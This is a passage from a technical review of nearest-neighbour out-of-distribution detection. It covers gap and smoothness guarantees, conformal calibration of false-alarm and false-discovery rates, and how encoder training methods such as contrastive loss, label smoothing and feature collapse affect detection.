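Of all the rules guaranteed to miss no OOD input when the user knows only τ, the threshold r_1 ≤ τ also raises the fewest false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a general procedure that accepts an input only if no allowed out-distribution consistent with the training data could produce it. When the user knows only τ, this procedure accepts exactly the union of balls. A rule with the guarantee must reject any input x farther than τ from all the training points, because, given what the user knows, those points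 could be the only possible ID inputs and x the only OOD input. This seems a stronger theoretical argument for neighbour distance than the match with an estimated Bayes rule.

The guarantee extends to any k. The k-th neighbour is never closer than the first, so r_k also exceeds τ for every OOD input. A larger k causes more false alarms, because an ID input needs k training points within τ to be accepted. But it also protects against contaminated training data, as in Gu and colleagues' theorem. If the training set contains up to k − 1 OOD inputs, r_k still exceeds τ for every OOD input.

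τ is hard to know because ID data does not reveal it. If the supports overlap in feature space, no positive τ is valid, even if they are separate in picture space. One could measure the gap to a few collections of OOD pictures, but the guarantee would then cover other out-distributions only if they were also at least that far away. Garov and Chaudhuri think such gaps are plausible in the features of a suitably trained network. They mention ImageNet and ImageNet-O as an example, which is surprising because ImageNet-O's makers deliberately selected pictures that fool image classifiers.

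### The price in false alarms

The detector with threshold τ flags every ID input that has no training point within τ. To bound how often these false alarms happen, we can divide the region where ID inputs occur into N cells, each of diameter at most τ. Two points in the same cell are then within τ of each other, so a new ID input causes a false alarm only if its cell contains no training points.

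1. If a cell has probability p, the new input lands in it with probability p, and all n training points miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. The cell therefore contributes at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected false alarm rate. This is at most p × e^(−np).
3. That expression is largest when p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718.
4. Adding up the N cells gives an expected false alarm rate of at most N/(en).

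The bound comes from *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011), and *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) restates it. Berend and Kontorovich define N as the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the space. This can make N slightly too small, because two points in such a ball can be 2τ apart. N should instead be the number of cells of diameter τ needed to cover the space.

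For a unit square and τ = 0.1, square cells need sides of about 0.071 to have a diameter of 0.1, so covering the square takes 15 cells per side, or 225 in total. An expected false alarm rate of 5% then requires 225/(0.05e), or about 1,700 training points. The table gives the same calculation for unit cubes in other dimensions. The last column is a lower limit for the easiest case, in which ID inputs are spread evenly over the cube. It holds because the fraction of ID inputs inside a ball of radius 0.1 is then at most the ball's volume.

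| Dimensions | Cells | Training points that suffice for any ID distribution | Fewest that could suffice for uniform ID inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 | 14 |
| 2 | 225 | 1,700 | 94 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 43,000 | 710 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 47 million | 57,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 10^16 | 12 billion |

Garov and Chaudhuri's own count for the square is higher, at up to 1,600 cells and about 330,000 training points. This is partly because their proof divides the space more finely and partly because it requires a false alarm rate below 5% for at least 95% of training sets, not just on average.

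Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that even a cleverer rule would need many training samples to guarantee low error. Suppose there are 3N points, all more than τ apart, with ID inputs uniform over 2N of them, chosen at random, and OOD inputs uniform over the other N. After N training samples, the learner has seen at most N of the points and cannot tell which of the rest are ID. If it accepts all the unseen points, it misses every OOD input, and if it flags them all, it flags at least half of all ID inputs. Accepting some and flagging others does not help, so no learner can guarantee an expected total error below the smaller of ε and (1 − ε)/2. A ten-dimensional unit cube has room for 10^10 points more than 0.1 apart, so with fewer than about three billion training points, no method can guarantee an error below this bound in that cube, even if it knows τ.

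If the user cannot bound how widely ID inputs spread, N can be arbitrarily large, and no sample size is enough for every ID distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri call detection in this case non-uniformly learnable. A learner can still reach any target error by collecting data until it has enough, but the amount it needs cannot be known in advance.

However, the bound depends on the number of cells, not directly on the number of features. If an encoder places each of ten classes in a tight cluster with a diameter below τ, ten cells are enough, and 74 training points bring the expected false alarm rate below 5% even with 512 features. With 50,000 training images, the bound allows about 6,800 cells at the same 5% level. The guarantee could therefore be useful in practice if training pulls ID features together and keeps OOD features away from them. But it is far from training-agnostic, since both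 the number of cells and the gap depend on the encoder.

A larger k raises the false alarm rate. To bound the rate for any k, a new ID input can be treated as one of n + 1 ID inputs in random order. It causes a false alarm only if its cell contains at most k of these inputs, counting itself. There are N cells, so at most kN of the n + 1 inputs can be in such cells, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The expected false alarm rate is therefore at most kN/(n + 1). With the CIFAR-10 settings of k = 50 and n = 50,000, keeping this bound below 5% allows only about 50 cells, compared with 6,800 for k = 1. Using a larger k to protect against contaminated training data can therefore greatly reduce the number of cells allowed, though the bound is pessimistic when all the cells are about equally likely.

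### Smoothness in place of a known gap

Garov and Chaudhuri also have results for disjoint supports without a known gap. They assume instead that one of the two densities is Hölder continuous with a known constant C and exponent γ. Bahri and colleagues also assume Hölder continuity, for the ID density.

If the OOD density is smooth, it must be close to zero near ID inputs, because it is zero at them. The learner can then accept small cells that contain at least one training point and miss at most a small fraction of OOD inputs. Suppose ID inputs fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the OOD density rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. Accepting everything within 0.1 of a training point extends the accepted region at most 0.1 beyond each end. The OOD density there is at most the distance from the end, so the miss rate is at most 2 × 0.1²/2, or 1%.

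If the ID density is smooth instead, few training points fall near any OOD input. The learner accepts a cell only if it contains at least l training points, with l set above the number that could plausibly fall near an OOD input. This rule closely resembles a threshold on r_k with k = l. Bahri and colleagues' guarantee for inputs with zero ID density uses the same idea, and both proofs rely on smoothness instead of the gap.

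The number of training points required is again very large in high dimensions. In the version with a smooth OOD density, the proof multiplies the small density near ID inputs by the volume of the whole region, so the cells must be tiny to compensate. With ten dimensions, C = γ = 1, ID inputs within a distance of 1 of one another and an allowed miss rate of 5%, the formula requires cells with a diameter of about 2 × 10^−10, and therefore more than 10^100 training points. The proof is loose, so these figures do not show that a detector needs this much data for realistic distributions. But if this is the theorem's only guarantee, it cannot explain good performance on real images.

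A learner that knows the shape of the ID support may also not need a gap, though the rule it uses is not a neighbour rule. If the support is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the learner can safely accept everything in the smallest convex region around the training points. In two or more dimensions, this still fails for some distributions. For example, if nearly all ID inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, the convex region around any finite sample leaves out almost the whole edge. If ID inputs have a density, this cannot happen and the learner succeeds with enough samples, but no fixed sample size works for every such distribution. Convexity also seems a poor description of trained features, since points halfway between ships and cats may well be OOD.

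Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether "near-OOD" detection, where unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, is feasible. The smoothness results partly resolve this question, since they allow OOD inputs arbitrarily close to ID ones. However, they still require disjoint supports, and a new type of ship might share some features with the old types.

### Fixing misses or fixing false alarms

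A detector with threshold τ has a miss rate fixed at zero, but its false alarm rate depends on the data. Practical detectors usually use the 95% threshold, T, which fixes the false alarm rate instead, so their miss rate varies.

By the same argument, a detector with threshold T detects every input from any out-distribution that stays farther than T from every possible ID input. If T is no larger than the true gap, the detector has a 5% false alarm rate and catches all OOD inputs. If T is larger, it will miss OOD inputs whose k-th neighbour is closer than T. In the toy example with five stored points, the threshold is 0.63 on a circle where points are at most 2 apart, so detection is guaranteed only for out-distributions more than 0.63 from every possible ID input.

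If k/n shrinks to zero as the training set size n grows, the distances between ID inputs and their k-th neighbours also shrink to zero, and so does T. For any fixed pair of distributions with disjoint supports, each OOD input is some positive distance from the ID support, so the detection rate of the ordinary 95% detector approaches 100%, even if the user does not know τ.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem for disjoint supports. No sample size is large enough for all pairs of distributions, and we cannot tell from the ID data whether the current sample is large enough for a given pair. Progress may also be extremely slow in high dimensions, because T then shrinks about as slowly as the blur term in the density estimate.

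Fang and colleagues state without proof that the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues is consistent when there is a gap of at least τ, the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, and the ID classes are themselves learnable. A consistent detector's total error approaches the best achievable, which is zero if the ID classes are also perfectly separable. The claim is true for a threshold of τ, by Garov and Chaudhuri's argument, but not for the usual threshold, which flags 5% of ID inputs however much data there is. To be consistent without knowing τ, a detector would have to let its false alarm rate fall as the training set grows, but slowly enough that T still shrinks to zero.

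## Proofs that bound false alarms only

The usual threshold is supposed to flag about 5% of ID inputs. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to the output of any trained model, can guarantee this rate for every out-distribution. The proof requires some ID inputs that played no part in building the detector, but it doesn't require a smooth ID density, a small number of features or a well-trained encoder.

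### The rank argument

The user holds back n ID inputs as a calibration set, so they appear neither in the encoder's training data nor among the stored features. The detector computes r_k for each of them, and later for each new input, always against the same stored features. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, give the conformal p-value of a new input as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1).

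Here the scores are the distances r_k, and the detector flags the input if p is at most α. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 5%, it flags a new input if at most 49 calibration distances are at least as large as its own.

The proof assumes that the new ID input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although each card affects which ones can follow.

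1. Combine the n calibration distances and the new distance into one list.
2. If the new input is ID, every ordering of the list is equally likely. The new distance is therefore as likely to be the largest as the second largest, and so on through all n + 1 places.
3. The detector flags the new input only if its distance is among the ℓ largest, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. The probability of this is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only lower it, because a tied calibration distance raises the p-value.

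With 19 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the detector flags a new input only if it is farther out than all 19, which happens to one ID input in twenty. By contrast, the density-based guarantee of Bahri and colleagues needed tens of millions of training inputs with 512 features.

Neighbour distances were among the first scores that researchers used in this way. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) describes a version from Laxhammar and Falkman (2010) that sums the distances to the k nearest neighbours. Laxhammar and Falkman later built a nearest-neighbour detector for unusual trajectories. According to *Conformal Prediction based Spectral Clustering* (2019), this detector has a low false alarm rate without tuning.

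### The luck of one calibration set

The 5% limit is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but most users have only one calibration set. If that set happens to contain few distant inputs, the threshold will be too low for as long as the detector is in use. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) quantify this effect using the known result that, if distances are continuous, the realised false alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution.

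To see why, replace each calibration distance with the share of all ID inputs that have a larger distance. These shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the realised false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them. With 1,000 calibration inputs and α = 5%, the rate follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution, which has a mean of about 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

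| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 31% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | below 0.01% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this with photographs of house numbers as the ID data. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 photographs, set α to 10%, and measured the false alarm rate for each set on the more than 520,000 remaining photographs. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

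A cautious user can raise the distance threshold to allow for an unlucky calibration sample. With 1,000 calibration inputs, flagging only inputs beyond the 41st-largest calibration distance, instead of the 50th, gives 90% confidence that the realised false-alarm rate is below 5%. The average rate is then 4.1%, so the detector detects fewer unfamiliar inputs. Bates and colleagues derive corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, but these lose more detections. One of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 at the same sample size and confidence.

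Novello and colleagues apply such a correction to benchmark results. At 99% confidence, it lowers the AUROC of Sun and colleagues' detector from 90.7% to 89.7%, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and fairly similar pictures as the OOD data. The lower figure allows for the chance that the ID test pictures made false alarms look rarer than they are.

### What breaks the guarantee

Sun and colleagues estimate their threshold on ID data, but the rank argument also requires those data to be new to the detector, which rules out the stored training features. Each stored point is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so a threshold calculation on those features has to leave it out, as *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) points out. That is easy to do, but the network has also been fitted to the training pictures, and may have packed their features more tightly than those of new pictures from the same source.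 New ID inputs would then look unusually distant, and the detector would flag too many of them.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* suggests that this effect can be modest. The experiment used simulated radar images and set the threshold from the reference features themselves, with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. Four networks flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new images made by the same process but at a slightly higher simulated viewing angle. Because the angle changed, the reuse of data may not explain the whole excess.

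Holding back data is a drawback when ID inputs are scarce. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) study alternatives that repeatedly refit the detector without some of the data and calibrate on the omitted points. They tested these with nearest-neighbour scores among others, but describe the resulting p-values as heuristic approximations, with no finite-sample proof. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, keep an exact guarantee by fitting the scoring model to reference and test inputs together, treating them symmetrically. For a deep encoder, this would mean retraining the network whenever new inputs arrive.

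Choosing k or the network layer on the calibration set causes a similar problem. If a user tries ten layers and keeps the one with the lowest 95% threshold, that threshold is low partly by chance, so new ID inputs will tend to exceed it more than 5% of the time. The simplest remedy is to choose k and the layer on separate data, then calibrate once.

Using several detectors at once can also push the false alarm rate above the limit. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates a nearest-neighbour detector and two others at 5% each, and one of its filters accepts only inputs that pass all three. The paper notes that the individual guarantees do not apply to the combination. The combined false alarm rate could be up to 15%, depending on how often the three detectors flag the same ID inputs. Calibrating one combined score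 would restore the 5% limit.

Gradual change in the ID inputs is probably the hardest problem to avoid in deployment. A camera lens gets dirty or the seasons change, and new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. If ID distances are roughly normally distributed, a drift of half a standard deviation raises a 5% false alarm rate to about 13%, and a full standard deviation raises it to 26%. Larger changes can make the detector flag far more inputs. The radar networks, trained on images with heavy added noise, flagged 45% to 94% of images from the same simulator without the noise, although they still classified those images accurately. Strictly speaking, these images are OOD, so the theorem does not count them as false alarms, but a user who wanted the classifier to handle them probably would.

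If the user knows how the ID distribution has changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose night photographs make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of new ID inputs. Each night photograph then gets a weight of 3 and each day photograph a weight of 7/9, and the p-value uses total weights instead of counts. Weighting cannot work if new ID inputs fall where the calibration distribution has no probability (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026), for example when they include night photographs but the calibration source never produces any.

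Even without any change, the 5% is an average over all ID inputs. A class that makes up 2% of them could be flagged every time without breaking the limit. The rare aircraft with only 30 training photographs is at risk of this when k is 50. Calibrating separately for each predicted class would limit the rate within each one, but at α = 5% the detector could never flag an input in a class with fewer than 19 calibration inputs. The calibration set also determines which inputs count as familiar. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) computes p-values from the distance to the 100th neighbour in the predicted class, and calibrates them only on inputs that the classifier labels correctly. This suits its aim of catching the classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't limit how often the detector flags ID inputs in general.

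### False alarms over many tests

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at a 5% false alarm rate. Someone who must investigate each flag may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most αj/m, and flags the inputs with the j smallest p-values. In a batch of ten with α = 10%, the cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.028 and 0.2, and the other six are larger than 0.9, the procedure flags three inputs.

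Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unusual calibration set moves them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a sense that still lets the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure control the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's test, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When both sets are large and there are three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, Fisher's test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

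Controlling errors over a batch requires a lot of calibration data, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). An example in Hennhöfer and Preisach's 2026 paper has 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and a false discovery limit of 10%. The smallest possible p-value, 1/1,001, exceeds the first nine cut-offs, so the procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. A perfect score detects every OOD input if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five, because the procedure then flags nothing unless some ID inputs also reach the smallest p-value by chance. Increasing the calibration set to 1,999 inputs raises the detection rate for five OOD inputs to 100%.

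The decision about one input also depends on the rest of the batch. In simulations with a score whose AUROC was 99%, the procedure detected a lone outlier 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250, although the outlier's p-value was the same in both.

Some users need to limit the chance of even one false alarm in the batch. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) proves that conformal p-values can also provide this guarantee. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, compares each p-value with α/m. For 1,000 test inputs and α = 5%, the correction needs at least 19,999 calibration inputs before it can flag anything.

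The false discovery rate also depends on which calibration set is drawn. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs, the rate exceeded its 10% limit for 31% of calibration sets. A correction designed to keep the rate within the limit for at least 90% of calibration sets succeeded, but it cut the average detection rate from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the correction cut the average detection rate only from 61% to 48%.

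Weighted p-values, and p-values from a model selected for each test input, may lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on. Lee and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 for an ID input, so a large value is evidence that the input is OOD. A version of the procedure for e-values controls false discoveries under any dependence. Lee and colleagues tested their method on prompts for language models, with 2,000 benign prompts as reference data and test batches of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. The method chose among twelve scoring models, none based on neighbours, and its detection rate was close to that of the best model chosen with hindsight. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) has the same dependence problem with its localised p-values and solves it with conditional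 calibration.

### The same guarantee for a useless score

None of these guarantees puts a lower limit on the detection rate. The rank argument uses only the order of the scores, so it would still hold if the detector replaced r_k with a random number and therefore flagged 5% of all inputs at random. It would also hold for a detector that flagged the inputs closest to the training data instead of the farthest. That detector would have a false alarm rate of at most 5% but would miss nearly every OOD input far from the training data. Guaranteed detection needs further information about OOD inputs, such as the known gap τ.

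A bad score therefore makes the detector miss more OOD inputs but does not affect the false alarm rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) states that a poorer learned model of the ID data should raise its detector's miss rate but not its false alarm rate.

In experiments by Bates and colleagues, detection varied widely under the same guarantee. They applied one detector, an isolation forest, to seven datasets with a false discovery limit of 20%. The average share of false discoveries was about 20% or less on all seven, but the detection rate was 98% on Shuttle, 68% on a set of credit card transactions, 1% on Cover and zero on ALOI.

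A high AUROC does not rule out such failures. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both had an AUROC of 90%, in batches where 5% of inputs were OOD. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a false discovery limit of 10%, one score detected 49.5% of OOD inputs and the other 0.02%. There were 19 ID inputs for every OOD input, so keeping false discoveries below 10% requires a cut-off that OOD inputs are at least 171 times as likely to pass as ID inputs. With the second score, OOD inputs were at most nine times as likely as ID inputs to pass any cut-off. That score ranked most OOD inputs above most ID inputs, which is enough for a good AUROC, but it rarely ranked them above the most extreme ID inputs.

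## Experiments that change how the encoder is trained

Conformal calibration limits false alarms for any score, even a poor one. Whether the detector also catches unfamiliar inputs depends on how well r_k ranks them, and that ranking depends on the encoder. Sun and colleagues call the method "agnostic to the training procedure" and support this claim by running the method on encoders with different architectures and training losses.

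The procedure runs on any encoder that turns an input into a vector, and the equality in Theorem 6.1 also holds for any encoder, but neither fact implies that the detector will catch many OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues consider compact, normalised features essential to the method's success, and training determines how compact the features are.

### The most that any rule on features can achieve

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same region. Let P and Q be the distributions of ID and OOD features. A detector that flags the region R has a false alarm rate of P(R) and a detection rate of Q(R), so its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance. The same limit applies to a detector that flags some inputs at random, because a randomised rule is an average of fixed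 ones.

On the invented circle, the distance is 0.85. A detector that flags both sparser arcs reaches this distance, since it flags every OOD input and 15% of ID inputs. With 5% false alarms, the limit on the detection rate is 90%, but the best rule catches only 60% of OOD inputs.

This distance depends on how the encoder is trained. An encoder can lower it to zero but cannot raise it above its value for the original pictures, since any rule on features is also a rule on pictures. If house numbers had the same distribution of features as ID pictures, every detector that uses these features would have a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, even though Theorem 6.1 would still hold.

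A good detection result gives a lower bound on the total variation distance. For example, an FPR95 of 30% means the detector catches 70% of unfamiliar inputs with 5% false alarms, so the distance is at least 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The distance could still be large when the result is bad, because the detector may be making poor use of the features.

A new training method could improve detection by increasing the total variation distance or by producing features whose differences straight-line distance captures better. Feature scaling shows that detection can improve without a larger total variation distance. Dividing each vector by its length discards information, so it cannot increase that distance. Yet it lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%, on Sun and colleagues' ImageNet encoder. Without scaling, FPR95 must have been about 99.5%, which is worse than flagging 5% of inputs at random. Clipping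 unusually large feature values also discards information, and it lowered FPR95 further, to 26.45%.

### Contrastive training

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Supervised contrastive training works more directly on the features by comparing each picture with the others in a batch. The loss is low when pictures of the same class have more similar feature vectors than pictures of different classes. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a similarity of 0.9 counted about 2.7 times as much as a similarity of 0.8, so the loss depended mostly on the closest pictures.

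They applied the same detector to encoders trained in each way. Average FPR95 fell from 29.15% to 11.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.68% to 38.47% on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for each OOD collection. LSUN, iSUN, SUN and the two Places collections consist mainly of scenes, SVHN contains house numbers, and iNaturalist contains living things.

| ID data | OOD data | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
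| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 27.97% | 2.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 18.50% | 1.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 24.68% | 20.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 26.74% | 8.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 47.84% | 23.02% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 59.77% | 30.18% |
| ImageNet | SUN | 68.88% | 48.99% |
| ImageNet | Places | 78.15% | 59.15% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 10.90% | 15.55% |

The improvement is large, but some of it may have come from longer training rather than the change of loss. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training ran for 500 passes through the data and cross-entropy training for 100. The contrastive encoder also classified ID pictures slightly more accurately, at 95.07% against 94.21%.

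Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, found much the same pattern for neighbour distance over a wider range of OOD collections. Contrastive training cut average FPR95 from 30.3% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 42.7% on ImageNet. Detection of Textures again got worse on ImageNet, with FPR95 rising from 11.9% to 15.8%.

Architecture mattered at least as much. In Peng and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and cross-entropy training throughout, neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 23.4% on a DenseNet-101, 36.8% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 68.5% on a ResNet-18. By the same measure, it missed 1.6% of the handwritten digits in MNIST with the DenseNet, 31.3% with the WideResNet and 83.5% with the ResNet.

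### Label smoothing

Bahri and colleagues used label smoothing, which changes the labels instead of the loss. With ten classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target for a picture of a ship is 0.91 for "ship" and 0.01 for every other class, instead of 1 and 0. Müller and colleagues observed in 2019 that label smoothing draws pictures of the same class together faster than pictures of different classes. Bahri and colleagues argue that it should therefore help neighbour distance separate ID from OOD inputs.

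Their Proposition 1 formalizes this argument. It assumes that the ID features fill a convex region and that smoothing shrinks this region towards a point inside it, multiplying distances by a factor γ_in. It also assumes that smoothing moves OOD inputs towards the region's original boundary, multiplying their distances from it by a weaker factor γ_out, between γ_in and 1. Then r_k at any OOD input beyond a certain margin grows relative to r_k at any ID input.

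Suppose ID features fill the interval from −1 to 1, an OOD input lies at 2, γ_in is 0.5 and γ_out is 0.8. The published formula has two wrong signs, so this example follows the description in words. The ID features shrink to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which halves the distances between them. The OOD input moves to 1.8, but its distance from the nearest ID feature rises from 1 to 1.3 because the edge of the ID interval moves inward by more than the OOD input does.

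The proof assumes that label smoothing shrinks ID distances more than OOD distances. It follows almost directly that their ratio changes in the detector's favour. Only experiments can establish whether the assumption holds. The proof also keeps the condition on k that required about 19 million neighbours with 512 features.

The experiments used small networks and k = 1. When the ID data was SVHN, smoothing raised AUROC from 72.2% to 85.5% against CIFAR-10 and from 85.7% to 90.6% against CelebA, a collection of faces. When the ID data was Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, smoothing helped in all five tests. When it was MNIST, three results improved, but AUROC fell from 96.6% to 95.0% against EMNIST and from 98.5% to 98.4% against KMNIST.

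Under the proposition's assumptions, AUROC could not fall for OOD inputs beyond the margin, because any pair already in the right order would stay in that order. The two decreases are small enough to be chance differences between training runs. Still, the gain on SVHN is good evidence that smoothing can help some encoders considerably.

### Fifty-six ways to train one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolated the effect of training better than the earlier comparisons. It tested 21 detectors on eight OOD collections, using 56 ResNet-50 networks all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The methods included heavy data augmentation, contrastive learning, training on deliberately perturbed pictures, and modern recipes designed for high accuracy.

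Better classifiers were not always better at OOD detection. Averaged over detectors, AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard network. Above that accuracy, AUROC fell slightly, with a correlation of only −0.08. Some recipes that improved accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, compressed the features and increased the overlap between ID and OOD inputs.

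Neighbour distance was less sensitive to changes in training than many of its competitors. Its performance rose only modestly with accuracy up to the standard level, and methods based on the geometry of features were comparatively stable. Krumpl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no detector is best for every training method. Their tuning also used some OOD examples, which a user with only ID data would not have.

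### When features collapse

A classifier's features keep information that helps separate its classes and may discard the rest. In an extreme form of this, called neural collapse, which can appear late in training, the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, those centres span only nine dimensions, even if each feature vector has 2,048 numbers.

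Collapse affects the guarantee of Garov and Chaudhuri in two opposite ways. Tight classes need few cells to cover them, which reduces false alarms. But OOD inputs may collapse onto the same points, leaving no gap τ.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied encoders trained on one kind of picture, such as satellite images or tissue samples. All the classes share the same sensor and visual style, so recognising that style does not help classification. Their illustration uses a linear encoder and a penalty on large weights. Keeping a direction that carries no class information raises the penalty without improving classification, so training removes it. An OOD input that differs from ID inputs only in that direction then has almost the same features as they do.

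They measured collapse by effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. Effective rank was close to the number of classes in six of their eight datasets. It was far higher in the other two, rocks and household waste, where pictures within a class vary much more.

Contrastive training made neighbour distance worse at detecting other kinds of pictures. Yang and colleagues report the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of FPR95 as used here. Averaged over the eight datasets, contrastive training raised this rate to 44.39%, from 34.98% with cross-entropy. For new classes of the same kind of picture, it lowered the rate from 70.28% to 64.68%. So contrastive training, which greatly helped on CIFAR-10, can hurt elsewhere, and its effect can depend on which inputs are OOD even when the ID dataset stays the same.

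#### A bound on neighbour scores

Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that is meant to explain why neighbour distance fails after collapse. It bounds the Wasserstein distance between ID and OOD scores, which is the average amount by which one group of scores must move to match the other. The bound is at most

ε + 4τ².

Here ε measures how much ID and OOD features differ in the class directions. The symbol τ² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the features' components outside those directions, not the gap from the earlier guarantee. The proof needs this bound to hold for OOD inputs as well as ID ones.

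The bound is wrong when τ is small. Suppose every ID vector lies at its class centre, and every OOD vector lies 0.1 from a class centre in a direction that the classes do not use. If the classes occur equally often in both groups, ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.04. But r_k is 0 for every ID input and 0.1 for every OOD input, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. The mistake comes from applying a result about squared distances to r_k, which is an unsquared distance. A correct bound would grow in proportion to τ.

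Even a corrected bound would not prove that detection fails. Detection depends on the order of the scores, not their size, so it can work even when the scores differ very little. In this example, any threshold between 0 and 0.1 separates the two groups perfectly, and the total variation distance is 1.

In real encoders, ID scores vary, and that variation can hide a small OOD displacement, so the mechanism is plausible even though the theorem does not establish it. Yang and colleagues found that, in 28 of 30 splits of the six strongly collapsed datasets, OOD features usually had larger components outside the class directions than ID features did, so some of the information needed for detection remained.

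#### Training against collapse

Their remedy uses a second network, DINOv2, trained without class labels on a wide variety of pictures. They remove the class directions from its features and train the new encoder to predict both what remains and the class labels. They discard DINOv2 after training. On a ResNet-50, this lowered the false alarm rate of neighbour distance at 95% detection from 34.98% to 22.71% for other kinds of pictures, but only from 70.28% to 68.39% for new classes of the same kind.

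The method needs no OOD examples from the user, but DINOv2 was trained on many kinds of pictures, so it gives the method prior knowledge of images beyond the user's own data. On its own, DINOv2 detected other kinds of pictures very well but new classes poorly. With Mahalanobis distance, its false alarm rate at 95% detection was 1.09% for other kinds of pictures and 81.21% for new classes.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* tested CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. Average AUROC was 93.66% with the penalty and 94.83% without it, although the penalty slightly improved classification. This is weak evidence that compact features hurt detection, because the comparison used one training run of each kind. Five runs with CenterLoss ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, and if the penalty made no difference, a single run without it would still beat all five about one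 time in six. The detector also used Mahalanobis distance and learned from OOD examples, so the result may not apply to r_k.

### Measuring the small differences separately

If collapse leaves a small but consistent difference between ID and OOD features, a different detector might find it without retraining the encoder. Peng and colleagues designed D-KNN to do this.

1. Scale the training features to length one and find the directions in which they vary most. For CIFAR-10, D-KNN uses nine directions. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it uses enough to hold 95% of the variation.
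2. Split each vector into its part along those directions and the remainder. Add the training mean back to each part and scale both to length one.
3. Compute a k-th neighbour distance for each part.
4. Subtract the average ID distance from each result, divide by its standard deviation, and average the two.

A simplified example, without the rescaling in step 2, shows why the split can help. Suppose the typical ID distance is 0.30 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.020 in the remainder, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An OOD input has distances of 0.30 and 0.050. Its combined distance is about 0.304, against 0.301 for a typical ID input, and this difference is too small to notice. After standardisation, its two scores are 0 and 6, so the average is 3.

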